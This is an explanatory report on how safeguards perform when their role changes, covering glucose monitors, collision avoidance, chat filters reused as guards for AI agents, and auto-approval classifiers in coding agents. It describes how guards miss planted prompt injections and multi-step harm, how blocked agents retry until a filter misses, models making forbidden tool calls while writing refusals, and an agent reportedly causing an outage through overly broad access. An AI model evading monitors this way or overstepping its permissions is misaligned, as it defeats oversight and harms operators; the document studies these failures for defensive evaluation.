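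This explanation of the Kiro incident is plausible but not established, because AWS did not publish its internal report and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people. The newspaper also described a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

Amazon responded with several new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, so the company at least thought a second person could help. This response is consistent with either account.

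A similar dispute arose the following month over outages in Amazon's retail business. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, describes a briefing note that mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, that none involved code written by AI, and that junior engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. A week later, another Fortune article (2026) cited a CNBC report that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. The retail outages are even weaker evidence than the December outage because the AI tools' role in them is unclear.

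Kiro's developers have since described a more cautious arrangement for their own operations. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an agent investigates alarms and proposes a diagnosis, and an engineer then decides what to do. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can restrict the rest. An agent needs far fewer permissions for this work than an engineer has, so there is little reason to give it the same access.

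### What the mechanisms have in common, and how they differ

The safeguard itself did not get worse in any of the four cases. The Tyler fault was already in the Therac-20, YouTube's classifiers had needed reviewers before the pandemic, Volvo's brake was as good as before, and Amazon's access controls worked as configured. Retesting each safeguard under its old conditions would therefore have revealed very little.

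The safeguards failed in different ways. Without its interlocks, the Therac-25 failed to stop dangerous treatments, and the failures came to light when patients were injured. When YouTube's classifiers were used without human review, they removed too many harmless videos, and the people who had posted them complained. Volvo's brake could not respond when it was needed because another controller had replaced it. At Amazon, if the newspaper's account is right, the permissions were too broad for a user with less restraint than an engineer, and the approval step that might have compensated did not apply.

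Some owners could have foreseen the problem more easily than others. YouTube could count how often reviewers overruled its classifiers. Uber and Volvo already knew that their systems conflicted. Amazon could have listed which engineers had access they didn't need. AECL's problem was the hardest to foresee, because the best evidence was a series of blown fuses at a hospital that had no reason to connect them with a different machine.

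These cases can't show how often changing a safeguard's role leads to failure, because they are well known only because something went wrong. A safeguard that adapted without trouble would rarely make the news or be investigated. The cases do show where to look for help a safeguard received that isn't recorded in an incident count.

The servers could have hidden some of the command checker's failures, as the Therac-20's hardware interlocks hid software faults. Suppose that, in the supervised year, three more hazardous commands got past both the reviewer and the checker, but the servers refused to run them because the engineers' accounts lacked the necessary rights. The engineers saw only an error message, and nobody recorded an incident. The checker would then have missed four of 13 demands, or 31%, instead of one of ten.

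If the company gives the agent an account with broader rights to keep it from getting stuck, the servers will stop refusing such commands. The agent would then make about 2,030 hazardous proposals in its year. At a 31% miss rate, around 625 of them would cause damage, compared with the earlier forecast of 200. The refused commands are probably still in the servers' logs, so the company could count them before changing the agent's permissions.

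## Which backstops were approved for a larger role, and on what evidence?

When a regulator has to approve a safeguard's new role, a successful change leaves records. The continuous glucose monitor is a well-documented example. US regulators first required people to confirm its readings before acting on them, and later allowed some monitors to send readings directly to insulin-dosing systems.

Many people with diabetes take insulin to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death. Traditionally, people choose a dose by pricking a finger and testing a drop of blood with a meter. A continuous monitor uses a thin wire under the skin to estimate glucose every five minutes, shows whether the level is rising or falling, and sounds an alarm if it gets too low. The usual target range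 is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

### Readings that a fingerstick had to confirm

Dexcom has sold continuous glucose monitors in the United States since 2006. At first, the approved instructions told users to confirm a reading with a fingerstick before acting on it. A wrong reading would normally lead to an unnecessary fingerstick rather than a wrong insulin dose, so a good safety record in this role was weak evidence that dosing straight from the monitor would be safe.

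The record also covered several different monitors. Dexcom's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring System Advisory Committee Briefing Materials* (2016) compares each generation with a laboratory analyser. In 2005, readings differed from the laboratory value by 26% on average, and 30% were badly wrong (off by more than 30%, or by more than 30 mg/dL when glucose was low). By 2014, the average difference in adults was 9%, and 2% of readings were badly wrong. Most of Dexcom's ten years of experience therefore came from less accurate devices. The accuracy figures for the current software came from 51 adults and 79 children.

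Some of the supervision was nominal, as it may have been with the command reviewer. Dexcom acknowledged that many users already decided on treatment without a fingerstick, and cited studies in which people took fewer fingersticks once they had a monitor. European regulators had also allowed the same monitor to guide dosing since May 2015. So people already had some experience of using the monitor in its new role, although nobody had counted how many doses they had chosen this way.

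Dexcom also cited data showing that users' HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average glucose over the past few months, did not rise when they did fewer fingersticks. This is weak evidence of safety, because an average can stay level while dangerous lows become more common.

### Dosing without a fingerstick

Dexcom asked the FDA to let its G5 glucose monitor replace fingersticks for treatment decisions. The company did not change the hardware or run a new clinical trial. Dexcom and the FDA had agreed that severe low blood sugar was too rare for a trial of reasonable size to measure the added risk.

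Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who confirm their readings have one severe low every 20 years, and that dosing without confirmation makes severe lows 50% more common. A trial would need about 3,100 people for a year, split evenly between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Dexcom used computer simulations instead. In the larger simulation, 200 virtual patients managed their diabetes for two weeks, once with a fingerstick meter and once with the monitor. Dexcom simulated each patient with 100 combinations of behaviour, and with both normal and impaired awareness of low glucose, since some people don't feel the usual warning signs. The table shows how often glucose fell below 50 mg/dL, which is dangerously low.

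| Simulated group | Lows per person per week, meter | Lows per person per week, monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, mixed awareness | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Adults, impaired awareness | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| Children, mixed awareness | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Children, impaired awareness | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Children, mixed awareness, first day of a sensor | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The monitor did at least as well as the meter except on children's first day with a new sensor, when lows were more frequent but shorter, averaging 21 minutes instead of 26. Dexcom attributed the shorter lows to the monitor's alerts.

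The second simulation modeled a single mealtime insulin dose for 50,000 virtual patients. When glucose was rising quickly, monitor users took extra insulin to allow for the trend and had more lows than meter users. Dexcom calculated that the low-glucose alerts would remove most of this added risk.

Mullally (2016) presented the FDA's assessment in *Dexcom G5 Mobile Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* and pointed out several assumptions behind these results. The meal simulation favoured the monitor by assuming that a timely alert always prevented harm and that meter users never tested themselves after eating. In the two-week simulation, the reduction in time spent below 70 mg/dL depended on alerts that users could choose not to set. The virtual patients also never exercised and always calibrated their monitors on schedule.

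The G5 was also least accurate at low glucose levels, where errors could be most dangerous. Between 40 and 60 mg/dL, 89% of readings in adults were within 15 mg/dL of the true value, but only 54% in children were. Mullally put the comparable figure for fingerstick meters at 95% or better. FDA staff thought the information about trends might make up for the lower accuracy, according to Managed Care, a trade magazine.

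Dexcom tested how 49 people, nine of whom had no training, would use the monitor in its new role. In one scenario, a user wakes at night with symptoms of low glucose that the display doesn't confirm. Some participants said they would ignore the symptoms and go back to sleep. Without a routine fingerstick, those symptoms might be the only sign that the reading was wrong.

Users still had to calibrate the monitor with a fingerstick every 12 hours. They also needed one if their symptoms didn't match the reading, if the number or trend arrow was missing, or if they had taken acetaminophen (paracetamol), which could make readings falsely high. Dexcom knew about that fault from the monitor's earlier use and wrote the instructions for the new role to account for it.

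An advisory panel voted 8–2 that the monitor was safe for the new use, 9–1 that it was effective, and 8–2 that its benefits outweighed its risks. FDA's *Brief Summary of the Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices Panel Meeting* (2016) records that most members found the evidence adequate as a whole. That evidence combined the device's existing record on the market with the simulations, the accuracy studies and the usability tests.

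The FDA approved the change in December 2016 on condition that Dexcom run a controlled clinical study of people using the monitor in the new way (FDA, 2016). The agency thus accepted indirect evidence before approval but required direct evidence afterwards. Dexcom also had to ask permission before making any change that affected safety, and to report each year how many devices it had sold so that the FDA could judge how common reported harms were.

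### Readings that go straight to a pump

Even with the G5, a person chose each dose and could reject an implausible reading, but an automated insulin system can act on a reading before anyone has seen it. In March 2018, the FDA created a class of "integrated" monitors that may send readings to such systems, and Dexcom's G6 was the first device in it. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) identifies the risk that a monitor might not perform well enough for the device connected to it.

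The rules set numerical requirements for accuracy in adults. Innolitics has republished the FDA's decision summary, which contains the G6's results.

| Monitor reading (mg/dL) | Allowed difference from laboratory value | Required share of readings, lower bound | G6 result | G6 lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | over 85% | 88.5% | 85.4% |
| 70 to 180 | 15% | over 70% | 74.1% | 71.4% |
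| Above 180 | 15% | over 80% | 85.5% | 82.8% |
| Below 70 | 40 mg/dL | over 98% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 70 to 180 | 40% | over 99% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Above 180 | 40% | over 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Whole range | 20% | over 87% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

The lower bound must meet the requirement. It is a cautious estimate, calculated to have only a 5% chance of being above the true share, so a small study can fail despite good results. The command checker's nine stops in ten demands give a lower bound of only about 61%, which would fail even the loosest requirement in the table.

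Repeated measurements on the same person also provide less evidence than the same number of measurements on different people. The top row of the table is based on 1,920 readings. Its lower bound is 85.4%, but would have been about 87% if all the readings had been independent. The bound is lower probably because readings from one wearer tend to be wrong in the same direction. Twenty hazardous commands from a single misguided plan would likewise be a poor substitute for 20 unrelated ones.

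Other requirements concern errors that matter especially to an automated system:

- The monitor may never read below 70 when the blood value is above 180, or above 180 when the blood value is below 70.
- It may show glucose clearly rising when it is actually falling fast, or the reverse, in no more than 1% of measurements.
- It may not leave gaps in the data long enough to stop a connected device from doing its job.

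Gaps in a glucose monitor's readings can cause a new kind of failure when the monitor's role changes. If the display goes blank, a person can prick a finger to check their glucose, but an automated system may have no other source of readings.

Dexcom had to collect new accuracy data. In two studies, 159 adults and 165 children completed tests comparing the monitor's readings with those from a laboratory analyser or, for the youngest, a fingerstick meter. In the main study, staff deliberately raised and lowered the glucose of participants aged 13 and over while watching them closely. This let the researchers test the monitor at dangerous glucose levels without waiting for them to occur by chance.

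Dexcom also retested the known acetaminophen fault. It had designed the G6 to resist the drug, and checked this by giving 70 adults with diabetes a standard dose. The average error rose only from 7% to 8%. But in laboratory tests with far higher concentrations, readings were up to 70 mg/dL too high when true glucose was 60. The monitor could then show about 130, a normal value that would not trigger an automated system to reduce insulin.

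The G6 could meet these accuracy requirements and still often fail to warn of low glucose. In adults, it missed 36% of 642 lows with the alert set at 55 mg/dL and 14% of 2,365 with the alert set at 70. If true glucose is 54 and the monitor reads 60, the reading is fairly accurate, but an alert set at 55 doesn't sound. The FDA's rules require the label to give the miss rate but set no maximum, so meeting them doesn't show that the monitor is a reliable alarm.

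The results for children were less clear. When the monitor read below 70 mg/dL, only 76% of its readings were within 15 mg/dL of the comparison value, well short of what the FDA required for adults. When a child's glucose was actually below 70, 87% of readings were that close. The monitor was fairly good at measuring real lows but also reported lows that weren't there. A false low might cause an automated system to give too little insulin, which is usually less urgent than too much. The FDA authorised the monitor from age two. Under its rules, accuracy in children should be similar to that in adults, but the agency judges whether the data are acceptable.

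The new accuracy rules came with a lighter review process. According to AJMC's *FDA Approves Dexcom G6, Streamlines Review for Similar Interoperable CGMs*, earlier monitors went through the FDA's most rigorous type of review, while later ones could take a faster route if they met the published requirements. A new monitor that passed the tests could qualify without ten years of history.

### The pump's software needed its own trial

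The FDA reviewed the dosing software separately from the glucose monitor, because a badly designed system can choose the wrong dose even when the monitor is accurate. In December 2019, it authorised Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ. The software raises, lowers or suspends insulin based on current and predicted glucose levels, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology*. Muoio reports in MobiHealthNews that the FDA based its decision on a randomised trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes.

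That trial tested how the software and the body affect each other, which no accuracy study could do. A reading changes the insulin dose, the dose changes the patient's glucose, and that changes the next reading. In such a loop, small errors might cancel out or add up.

The FDA later cleared Control-IQ for children aged 6 to 13, but required Tandem to extend an ongoing safety study to them because of remaining uncertainty (Innolitics). The agency reviewed a newer version, Control-IQ+, in April 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026).

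Some glucose monitors are approved to replace fingersticks when a person decides each dose, but not to supply readings to systems that dose automatically. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database has a separate category for these monitors, and FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* placed Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 2 in it.

Approval doesn't prove that a device will keep working well. The same database lists three recalls of Abbott monitors in the FDA's most serious category between April 2023 and January 2026. It doesn't give the reasons, so it's unclear whether the recalls were related to the change of role.

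### Collision avoidance without a pilot on board

Aviation engineers faced a similar problem when aircraft began to fly without a pilot on board. The airborne collision alerts described earlier come from TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its developers validated it with a pilot on board who could look for the other aircraft and respond within seconds.

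A remote pilot can't look out of the window, and both the alert and the pilot's response have to travel over a communications link. In an invented example, an alert comes 25 seconds before two aircraft would meet, and the aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second once the pilot responds. A pilot who responds after five seconds gains 500 feet of separation, while one who responds after 15 seconds gains only 250 feet from the same alert. If the link fails, the pilot may not respond at all.

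Engineers developed and tested a separate system, ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft. They could reuse what they knew about tracking other aircraft, but not the assumption about how quickly a person would respond. This is a weaker example of transfer than the glucose monitor because a different system took on the new role. But ACAS Xu may be the better model for a safeguard whose design depends on a person's reactions.

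### Where the comparison with content filters breaks down

Glucose and distance are physical quantities that somebody can measure independently. A laboratory can analyse a blood sample to find out how wrong the monitor was. A company has no such measurement for whether a message is dangerous, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

The difference is smaller for commands. The company could run a command on an isolated copy of its servers and see which files disappear, but that wouldn't show whether the user wanted them deleted.

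The FDA could also require accuracy throughout the G6's reporting range of 40 to 400 mg/dL, since researchers can collect readings in every part of it. Commands and messages don't lie along a scale, so a test can include thousands of them and still miss a whole type of hazard.

The most serious difference is that an AI agent can respond to the safeguard. A patient's glucose doesn't drift towards values the monitor misreads, except by coincidence. Blocked agents often try again, and the version that gets through will tend to be one the filter is bad at catching. A miss rate measured on the agents' first attempts would then be too low, however many the company tested.

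## Do filters built for chat recognise harmful actions by agents?

Many companies that deploy an agent already have a filter that has screened a chatbot for years. In 2026, several research groups tested such filters on agents, and some widely used ones missed most of the harmful behaviour. Other guard models did much better on the same tests, so a company can't assume that its own filter will either catch or miss harmful actions by agents.

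### What a guard model reads

Developers usually build a guard model by training an existing language model on examples of safe and unsafe messages. To check a message, a program inserts it into a fixed prompt that lists the forbidden categories, and the guard model outputs a label. The probability it assigns to that label serves as its confidence. As *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) explains, a guard runs alongside another model without changing it, so a company can easily connect its chat filter to an agent.

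If someone asks a chatbot how to make nerve gas, a filter can recognise the danger from the words alone. An agent's trajectory, however, consists largely of tool calls, which name a tool and give values for its settings, usually in a structured format such as JSON. The same value can be harmless in one call and harmful in another. For example, an agent may need to send an API key, which works like a password between programs, to the service that issued it, but sending that key to an unrelated weather service would leak it.

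Harm can also build up over several steps. An agent might copy a customer list to a temporary folder, compress it and upload the file to an outside address, and each step on its own looks like ordinary office work. *PASTABench* (2026) notes that guards typically judge each decision separately, which makes such sequences hard to detect. Some guards read the whole trajectory, but give a verdict only after the agent has finished. Sometimes the harm comes from a step the agent leaves out, such as a backup before a risky update. Guards mostly look for forbidden actions, according to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, so they may find nothing to flag.

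An agent's words can even contradict its actions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) examined cases in which models made forbidden tool calls after a jailbreak attempt, a message designed to get around a model's safety training. In 432 of GPT-5.2's 900 cases, the model made the forbidden call even though its text contained a refusal or a disclaimer. A filter that read only the text could easily have let these cases through.

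To test a chat filter on a trajectory, *AgentDoG* (2026) splits the trajectory into exchanges, runs the filter on each, and counts the whole trajectory as unsafe if the filter flags any of them. This keeps the input close to a chat, but the filter can't connect one exchange with the next. The method can also increase false alarms. If a filter has the 9% false alarm rate that *What Can Be Enforced?* measured for Llama Guard 3, and its errors are independent, it would flag about 85% of harmless trajectories with 20 exchanges.

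### One filter, two kinds of input

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested a small chat filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on chat and agents. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged cases that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe cases that the filter flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The filter scored between about 75 and 85 out of 100 on four tests made of user prompts, but only 9.83 on ATBench, which is made of agent trajectories. Llama Guard 3, which is more than ten times larger, scored 7.30 on ATBench.

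*ATBench* (2026), which describes the test, reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged only 3.8% of the 497 unsafe trajectories among the 1,000 synthetic ones. Its miss rate was therefore about 96%, compared with 15% on the curated violations in *What Can Be Enforced?*. It hardly ever flagged a safe trajectory, so a company that judged the filter by complaints about blocked work would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

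Pham and colleagues then retrained the small filter. They took 1,000 cases from public chat datasets and used a language model to rewrite them as conversations, agent trajectories and records of several agents working together. The training rewarded the filter for labelling each version correctly and for forming similar internal representations of different versions of the same case. It also penalised misplaced confidence, especially overconfidence. The retrained filter, UniGuard, scored 66.40 on ATBench, and its average score on the chat tests fell by only about a third of a point.

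UniGuard's improved F1 of 66.4 on ATBench is the same as a guard would get by flagging every trajectory, with 100% recall and 49.7% precision. The score alone is therefore not enough to establish whether the retrained filter distinguishes safe trajectories from unsafe ones.

Another experiment does suggest that UniGuard learned something about the cases themselves. For each version of a case, Pham and colleagues found the item with the most similar internal representation in the filter. That item was another version of the same case only 3% of the time with the original filter, compared with 43% with UniGuard.

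### Unfamiliar format or unfamiliar danger?

The prompt tests and ATBench differ in content as well as format. ATBench includes dangers that hardly ever arise in chat, such as an agent choosing a malicious tool. A chat filter might miss these because it can't follow the format or because its training never covered them, and the drop in F1 doesn't show which.

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) allows a better comparison because all its cases have a similar format. Each consists of an agent's history and the tool call it proposes next. In one set of cases, the user asks for something harmful. In another, the request is harmless, but an attacker has planted malicious instructions in some of the data the agent reads. The table counts borderline tool calls as unsafe, and its false alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

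| Guard | Caught when the user asked for harm | Caught when instructions were planted | False alarms in the planted-instruction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (chat filter) | 81% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (chat filter) | 85% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-4o (general-purpose) | 96% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard (trained on agents' steps) | 97% | 89% | 7% |

The chat filters did reasonably well on agents when the user's request was harmful. But the request was part of their input, so they may have recognised the danger there, as they would in a chat, without understanding the tool calls at all. When the request was harmless and the only signs of danger were in the data and the tool call, the filters missed most of the harmful calls.

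So a filter's record in chat may still be useful evidence about harmful requests that users type to an agent, but it is poor evidence about harmful instructions planted in what the agent reads. In the section on standards, the company assumed the chat filter would miss 20% of these planted instructions. If it missed 78%, as Llama Guard 3 did here, its overall miss rate in the new role would be between about 39% and 69%, rather than between 10% and 40%.

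### Can the filter read structured data?

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guards on more than 1,000 cases. They started with trajectories in which an agent had completed its task correctly, and edited each one to introduce one of 12 kinds of risk, such as the agent sending an API key to a tool that has no use for it. They cut off each trajectory at the dangerous step to test whether a guard could stop the agent in time.

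Llama Guard 3 flagged 19% of the unsafe trajectories. It caught every case where the agent unnecessarily passed on a user's personal details, presumably because such details look similar in a tool call and in a message. It caught less than 4% of the cases with planted instructions. The overall figure is a slightly unfair measure of a chat filter, because some of the 12 risks are closer to programming errors, such as a tool description that doesn't specify whether a value should be a number or text.

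Chen and colleagues also compared the models' scores with their results on other benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 with a benchmark that tests how well models handle structured data, 0.63 with one that tests coding, and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. They conclude that a guard must be able to parse a tool call before it can judge whether the call is dangerous.

If the same is true of chat filters, a company choosing between two of them for an agent would learn little from how they performed in chat. A filter that resists every trick people try in conversation could still miss an out-of-place value in a long block of JSON. The company would probably learn more by running both filters on a few hundred of the agent's own tool calls.

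The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. The jailbreak benchmark measures whether a model itself complies with harmful requests, while a filter has to recognise them. Even if the comparison included all 20 guards, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.05 would run from about −0.4 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation would still be possible. The result is a good reason to doubt that a filter's record on chat predicts its performance on agents, but it doesn't prove that the record is worthless.

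The guards were about as accurate on long trajectories as on short ones, and somewhat more accurate at 15 steps or more than at five. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer trajectory contains more of the agent's behaviour relative to the fixed descriptions of its tools, so odd behaviour is easier to spot. But because they introduced a specific fault into each trajectory, the result doesn't show how guards handle harm that builds up over many innocent-looking steps.

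### Mistakes made with high confidence

Companies often have a filter handle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a human reviewer. This works only if the filter is "calibrated", meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%.

Pham and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error. They grouped a guard's verdicts by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct, and averaged the gaps. If a guard is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 60 are correct, the gap for that group is 35 percentage points.

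The small Qwen3Guard filter had a calibration error of 4 to 8 points on the prompt tests, but 49 points on ATBench. Given its F1 score, it can't have been right much more than half the time there, so it must have assigned near-total confidence to most of its answers. Llama Guard 3 had an error of 39 points. Every public guard in the study had an error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input.

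Suppose a filter receives 100 dangerous chat messages. It blocks 80, passes five and sends the 15 it scores as uncertain to a reviewer, who catches 14. Six dangerous messages get through, so the company sees a 6% miss rate and attributes it to the filter alone.

Now the company uses the filter on an agent, without a reviewer. Even if the filter's confidence is as reliable as before, the company needs another way to handle the 15 uncertain cases. If it passes them, 20 dangerous cases get through instead of six. If it blocks them, only five get through, but it also blocks every harmless case the filter is unsure about.

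If the filter becomes overconfident on agents, keeping the reviewer may not help much either. Suppose it blocks ten of the 100 dangerous cases and passes 87, all with high confidence, and sends only the other three to the reviewer. At least 87 dangerous cases then get through, however careful the reviewer is.

Poor calibration can also overwhelm reviewers. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which a guard should have decided at least 80% of cases automatically. They then tested UniGuard and a version trained without the penalty for misplaced confidence on ATBench at that threshold. UniGuard decided 73% of cases automatically, but the other version decided only 34%. With the other version, a company that had hired enough reviewers for 200 of every 1,000 cases would have had about 660 to review. UniGuard was better calibrated but less accurate on the cases it decided, with an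 F1 of 75 against 88 for the other version.

### A filter that blocks ordinary work

A filter trained on text can also make the opposite error. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a safeguard that checks an agent's proposed actions with fixed rules, a small classifier and a language model. The classifier was trained on about 16,000 text samples to detect prompt injection, and it was 98.8% accurate on samples held back from training.

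Fokou then fed the safeguard 50 legitimate actions, such as writing a file or sending an email. The classifier wrongly blocked 14 of them as prompt injection, each with a confidence of 1.00, so a higher confidence threshold would not have helped. The language model blocked another four, bringing the total to 18 of the 50, or 36%. Fokou attributes the classifier's errors to a mismatch between the suspicious text it was trained on and the contents of ordinary agent actions.

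Because the estimate is based on only 50 actions, the classifier's actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 42%. Even 16% would disrupt an agent's work, and it is far higher than a company would expect after seeing 98.8% accuracy.

Fokou then stopped using the classifier on seven types of action and sent those to the language model instead. With this change, the safeguard blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions and stopped 277 of the 280 harmful ones. It had stopped all 280 when the classifier checked everything. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Fokou had added rules after earlier tests revealed gaps. Like the hypothetical command checker, the safeguard doesn't examine the contents of scripts.

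Llama Guard 3 and Fokou's classifier both did well on text, but when used on agents, one mostly missed harm and the other blocked harmless work. A company that reuses its chat filter on agents therefore can't tell whether to make it stricter or more lenient until it has found out which error the filter makes.

### Guards that do better

Tests of other guards on the same trajectories provide the strongest evidence against blaming guard models in general. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) adapted ATBench to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and to OpenAI's Codex. The table combines its results with those from the original ATBench. The false alarm rates were calculated from the published scores.

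| Guard | Misses, ATBench | Misses, OpenClaw | Misses, Codex | False alarms, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (chat filter) | 96% | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (chat filter) | 69% | 40% | 66% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (general-purpose) | 30% | 13% | 21% | 26% |
| AgentDoG (trained on trajectories) | 11% | 7% | 8% | 28% |

Qwen3.5-397B, a general-purpose model, and AgentDoG, a guard trained on trajectories, missed far less than the chat filters. AgentDoG is much smaller than Qwen3.5-397B, so size isn't the main reason for its success. However, AgentDoG and the ATBench test belong to the same project, so the test may suit AgentDoG unusually well.

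The table also shows that a filter's performance can vary between agent systems. Llama Guard 3 missed 60% of the unsafe trajectories from one system and 90% from another. A company that tested its filter only on OpenClaw would not know how well it worked on Codex.

A guard trained on agents can fail when the task changes, just as one with a long record on chat can. Pham and colleagues tested PolicyGuard-4B, a model trained to detect when an agent's trajectory breaks a written policy. It had an F1 of 88 on the benchmark for that task but 7 on ATBench, where it scored slightly below Llama Guard 3.

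The better guards also block a lot of safe work. On the original ATBench, GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe trajectories but flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Half the trajectories in that test are unsafe, whereas nearly all real ones would be safe. If the company's agent produced a million trajectories, 200 of them unsafe, a guard with GPT-5.4's rates would stop 174 of the unsafe ones and block about 400,000 safe ones. Its F1 score would fall from 77 to less than 0.1 out of 100, although its miss rate and false alarm rate would be the same. The company should therefore ask for those two rates and not rely on an F1 score from a balanced test.

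Better instructions can sometimes reduce the false alarms. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, whether a trajectory was safe, it flagged 82% of the unsafe ones and 86% of the safe ones, so it was useless as a guard. When they named four broad kinds of risk and asked which, if any, was present, it flagged 83% of the unsafe ones and only 16% of the safe ones. Other models improved less or got worse. With the same instructions, GPT-5 mini raised few false alarms but missed most of the unsafe trajectories.

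Much of this evidence comes from synthetic or edited trajectories, and *ATBench* warns against treating its own as equivalent to what deployed agents do. It also compares results with R-Judge, an older benchmark built from records of real agents. GPT-5.2 was 91% accurate on R-Judge and 69% on ATBench, while AgentDoG was 92% accurate on R-Judge and 64% on ATBench. Real behaviour may be easier to judge, or R-Judge may contain simpler cases. Training on synthetic trajectories does seem to help with real ones. After training on 2,000 synthetic trajectories, a small general-purpose model improved from 81% to 88% accuracy on R-Judge.

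The general-purpose models in these tests date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. Some coding products already use such models to approve an agent's actions. But if the company replaces its chat filter with a better guard, or retrains it as Pham and colleagues did, it gives up most of the old filter's track record. It might do best to keep the old filter for messages people type to the agent, where that record is still relevant, and test a new guard on the tool calls.

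## What happens when an automated check replaces human approval?

The best-documented guards for tool calls are in coding agents. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex the following month. Both send risky actions to a second model for approval instead of asking the user.

### What the replacements receive and decide

Auto mode checks what the agent reads as well as what it does. When the agent opens a file or a web page, a probe scans the content for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. When the agent proposes an action that the fixed rules don't allow, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls.

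Anthropic deliberately left the agent's stated reasons and tool results out of the classifier's input. An agent could write a persuasive but false reason for a dangerous action, and planted instructions usually arrive in tool results. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions. However, without them the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

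The classifier applies its rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its configuration guide. It blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. It blocks others, such as a force-push (which overwrites a code project's shared history), unless an exception applies or the user specifically requested the action. For example, "force-push this branch" counts as a specific request, while "clean up the repo" is too general.

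OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes a different arrangement, in which the reviewer considers only requests to leave Codex's sandbox.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows |
| The reviewing model receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus tool results and what the agent tells the user |
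| After a refusal, the agent must | Find a safer way | Find a safer way, or stop and ask the user |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

The Codex reviewer is also an agent, and can look things up without changing anything. It could find out where a job number came from, but it also reads more text that might mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

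Once the agent reaches the limit on refusals, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if the agent is running in a script with no user to ask. In Codex, the user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may still refuse it.

### Permissions written for the supervised role

When people approved actions by hand, many wrote rules to reduce prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything.

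Auto mode suspends these broad rules because they could let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. A user who wrote such a rule probably had a few familiar scripts in mind. The rule may have caused no trouble for a year, but that is poor evidence of what an agent might run under it overnight.

Narrow rules, such as one that allows the project's tests to run, stay in force, so matching commands still skip the classifier. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that the rule's writer didn't anticipate. Users can remove most of this risk with a setting that suspends the narrow rules too, but they then wait for the classifier more often.

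OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff also allowed every command beginning with "python". It advises users to write narrower rules, since broad ones can remove the boundary that Auto-review is supposed to guard.

### The first published error rates

Anthropic published tests of auto mode in March 2026. The table shows the results for the classifier's fast first stage alone and for both stages together.

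| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At these rates, using the fast stage alone would result in about 130 incidents and 850,000 false alarms a year for the company's agent, which takes 10,000,000 actions and makes 2,000 hazardous proposals a year. Using both stages would result in 340 incidents and 40,000 false alarms. The company could instead have a person check what the fast stage flags, but they would have to read about 2,300 commands a day.

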